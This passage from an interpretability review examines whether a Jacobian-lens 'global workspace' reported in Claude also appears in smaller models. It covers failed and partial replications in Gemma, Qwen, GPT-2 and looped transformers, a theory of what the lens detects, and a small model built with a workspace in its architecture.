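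The project did not reproduce the selectivity finding in Gemma-2-9B. Exchanging "Spanish" for "French" changed both the language the model named and the language in which it continued the passage. Blocking the J-space lowered performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, but removing random directions lowered it by 31.8%, so the J-space wasn't especially important for reasoning. The project concludes that selectivity is a property of much larger models.

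That conclusion may be premature, because the Gemma test removed the same 40 directions on every input, whereas Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active ones at each position. In the two Qwen models, the project did choose directions separately for each input and still found no special effect on reasoning, but it might have missed important directions there too.

Another control didn't improve steadily with size. The France-to-China swap shouldn't affect answers about Germany. It didn't in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but in the 1.5-billion Qwen model and the 9-billion Gemma model it changed the answer for Germany's capital to Beijing or made Berlin much less likely. Because Qwen and Gemma differ in more than size, these results can't show at what size the workspace becomes cleaner.

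Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, reached a different conclusion with two small models of an unusual design, looped transformers, which pass their activations through the same layers several times. Ouro (2.6 billion parameters) uses its 48 layers four times, and Huginn (3.5 billion) uses a core of four layers sixteen times in their tests. They report that both models have a workspace that can be read and steered, and that the models use it selectively.

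The number of layers a model applies to each token may be a better measure of size here than its parameter count. Ouro applies 192 layers to each token, three times as many as Qwen3.6-27B, the ordinary transformer that Wang and Reid used for comparison. If a workspace mainly requires many steps of processing, a looped model could have one with relatively few parameters. Training may matter too. Wang and Reid could make Ouro name a concept they had inserted into its activations, but all 97 attempts with Huginn failed. Unlike Huginn, Ouro was trained to predict the next token at the end of every loop.

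Wang and Reid also found that one negative result disappeared when they removed ten directions instead of one. Researchers would therefore have to try several strengths and kinds of intervention before concluding that a small model has no workspace.

The clearest failure is in *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, where a self-described beginner compared the J-lens with the logit lens, an older method that applies the model's output step directly to an earlier layer. The J-lens was worse at recovering the model's next token in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. It was also worse at identifying later tokens.

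This experiment tests the lens more than the workspace. In Claude, too, the J-lens seldom shows the next token until the last few layers, because the middle layers hold concepts the model is using rather than its immediate output. The experiment fitted the lens to at most 150 sequences instead of about a thousand, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. A better test would use questions that GPT-2 can answer and look for an intermediate concept that it uses but doesn't output, such as "spider".

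| Model | Parameters | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and medium | 0.12 and 0.36 billion | *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* | J-lens worse than the logit lens |
| A small open model | 0.8 billion | *The Jacobian lens* | Intermediate words found, no interventions |
| Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 | 1.5 to 9 billion | *JLence* | Causal effects but no selectivity |
| Ouro and Huginn | 2.6 and 3.5 billion | Wang and Reid | Causal effects and selectivity reported |

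Finding readable words in a small model is weak evidence of a workspace in any case. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions the lens favours. For a direction $v$, the strength of its response is

$$\|J v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

where $a$ is the average size of the effect of a small change along $v$, $\rho_\tau$ measures how steady the effect is across later positions, and $\rho_c$ how similar it is across texts. Both $\rho$ terms lie between 0 and 1. A direction with an effect of 10 that almost cancels out across texts ($\rho_c = 0.05$) scores at most 0.5. One with an effect of only 2, but with both $\rho$ terms at 0.9, scores 1.62.

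Ostrow and colleagues trained a toy transformer on sequences generated by a few hidden variables, and could predict how the lens would rank the directions for those variables. The lens will therefore find something in any network with consistent directions, whether or not many processes share them, so only interventions can show that the directions are widely shared.

*The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) looked for an effect of size without the J-lens. In the neural version of global workspace theory, information enters the workspace abruptly, a process called ignition. Rahbar measured how abruptly linguistic information becomes readable from one layer to the next in several model families. Rahbar had predicted sharper transitions in larger models, but the results didn't confirm this.

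The measure may be too coarse to settle the question. It fits a curve with steepness $\beta$ to accuracy across layers, and most of the transition takes about $4.39/\beta$ layers. The average $\beta$ for ordinary transformers was 130, which corresponds to about 0.03 layers. Accuracy can only be measured at whole layers, so the data can hardly distinguish between curves this steep.

### Training a workspace from scratch

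There seems to be no published attempt to rebuild Claude's workspace in a small model trained from scratch. One obstacle is that the mechanism is only partly specified. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, points out in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026) that the J-lens finds the variables a model stores but not the algorithms that compute them. Gurnee and colleagues don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space. A builder would have to invent that step, so a failed rebuild might only show that the invention was wrong.

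Nanda's review, which includes a partial reproduction in Qwen3.6-27B, also explains why a model might develop a workspace. A model that reasons in several steps before producing a token has to store the intermediate results somewhere. Using one shared direction for a concept is efficient when many parts of the model write and read it, but if only one part writes it and one other part reads it, those two can use a private direction. By this argument, a network trained on a single task would be unlikely to develop a workspace, however many parameters it had.

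*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) describes the closest experiment, which built the workspace into the architecture of a model with 6.9 million parameters. The model was trained to answer questions about people, objects and places. One module reads only who holds each object, and another reads only where each person is. They can exchange information only through a shared channel, so a question such as "Where is the football?" requires both modules and the channel. Switching off the channel reduced accuracy on these questions by 69 to 78 percentage points, but by at most 2.3 points on questions about a single fact.

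He and Wu also tested what the channel carried. Suppose that in one story Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second story, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The researchers copy the first module's message from the second story into the first story. The model will output "room" if the message has no effect, "kitchen" if the message contains a finished answer, and "hospital" if the message names the holder and the second module looks up that person's location. The model gave the last kind of answer in 97% of cases, compared with 0.4% without the copied message.

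Training data affected which mechanism the model learned. He and Wu trained two models that differed only in their data, using a variant in which the first module could read both sets of facts. In one model, the second module combined the message with its own facts in all 512 test cases. For the other, they had made the second module's facts useless by randomising them during training, and the message carried a finished answer in 511 cases. Both models answered almost every ordinary question correctly and failed without the channel, so neither accuracy nor ablation could distinguish them.

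In another design, one module could read all the facts, and the output could also read the workspace directly. Two models of this kind hardly used what the workspace sent back to the modules. Blocking it left 2,017 of 2,048 answers correct. A network can therefore solve its task without relying on the workspace built into its architecture.

The model He and Wu built shows that 6.9 million parameters are enough for a simple workspace on a narrow task, if the architecture leaves no other route. It can't show whether an ordinary transformer of that size would form one by itself. He and Wu's model also doesn't have to recognise a language or work out what kind of animal spins webs. A small model may lack these upstream capabilities, much as Korznikov and colleagues' children's-story model probably lacks abstract reasoning.

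Researchers could separate these possibilities by training ordinary small transformers on one hidden variable, such as a country supplied as a clean symbol, and varying how many tasks use it. They would then swap the variable's direction and check whether the answers to all the tasks change together. If model size were fixed and a shared direction appeared only as the number of tasks increased, the variety of training would be the likely cause. If more tasks never produced a shared direction in small networks but did in wider or deeper ones, that would be much better evidence that a workspace depends on size.
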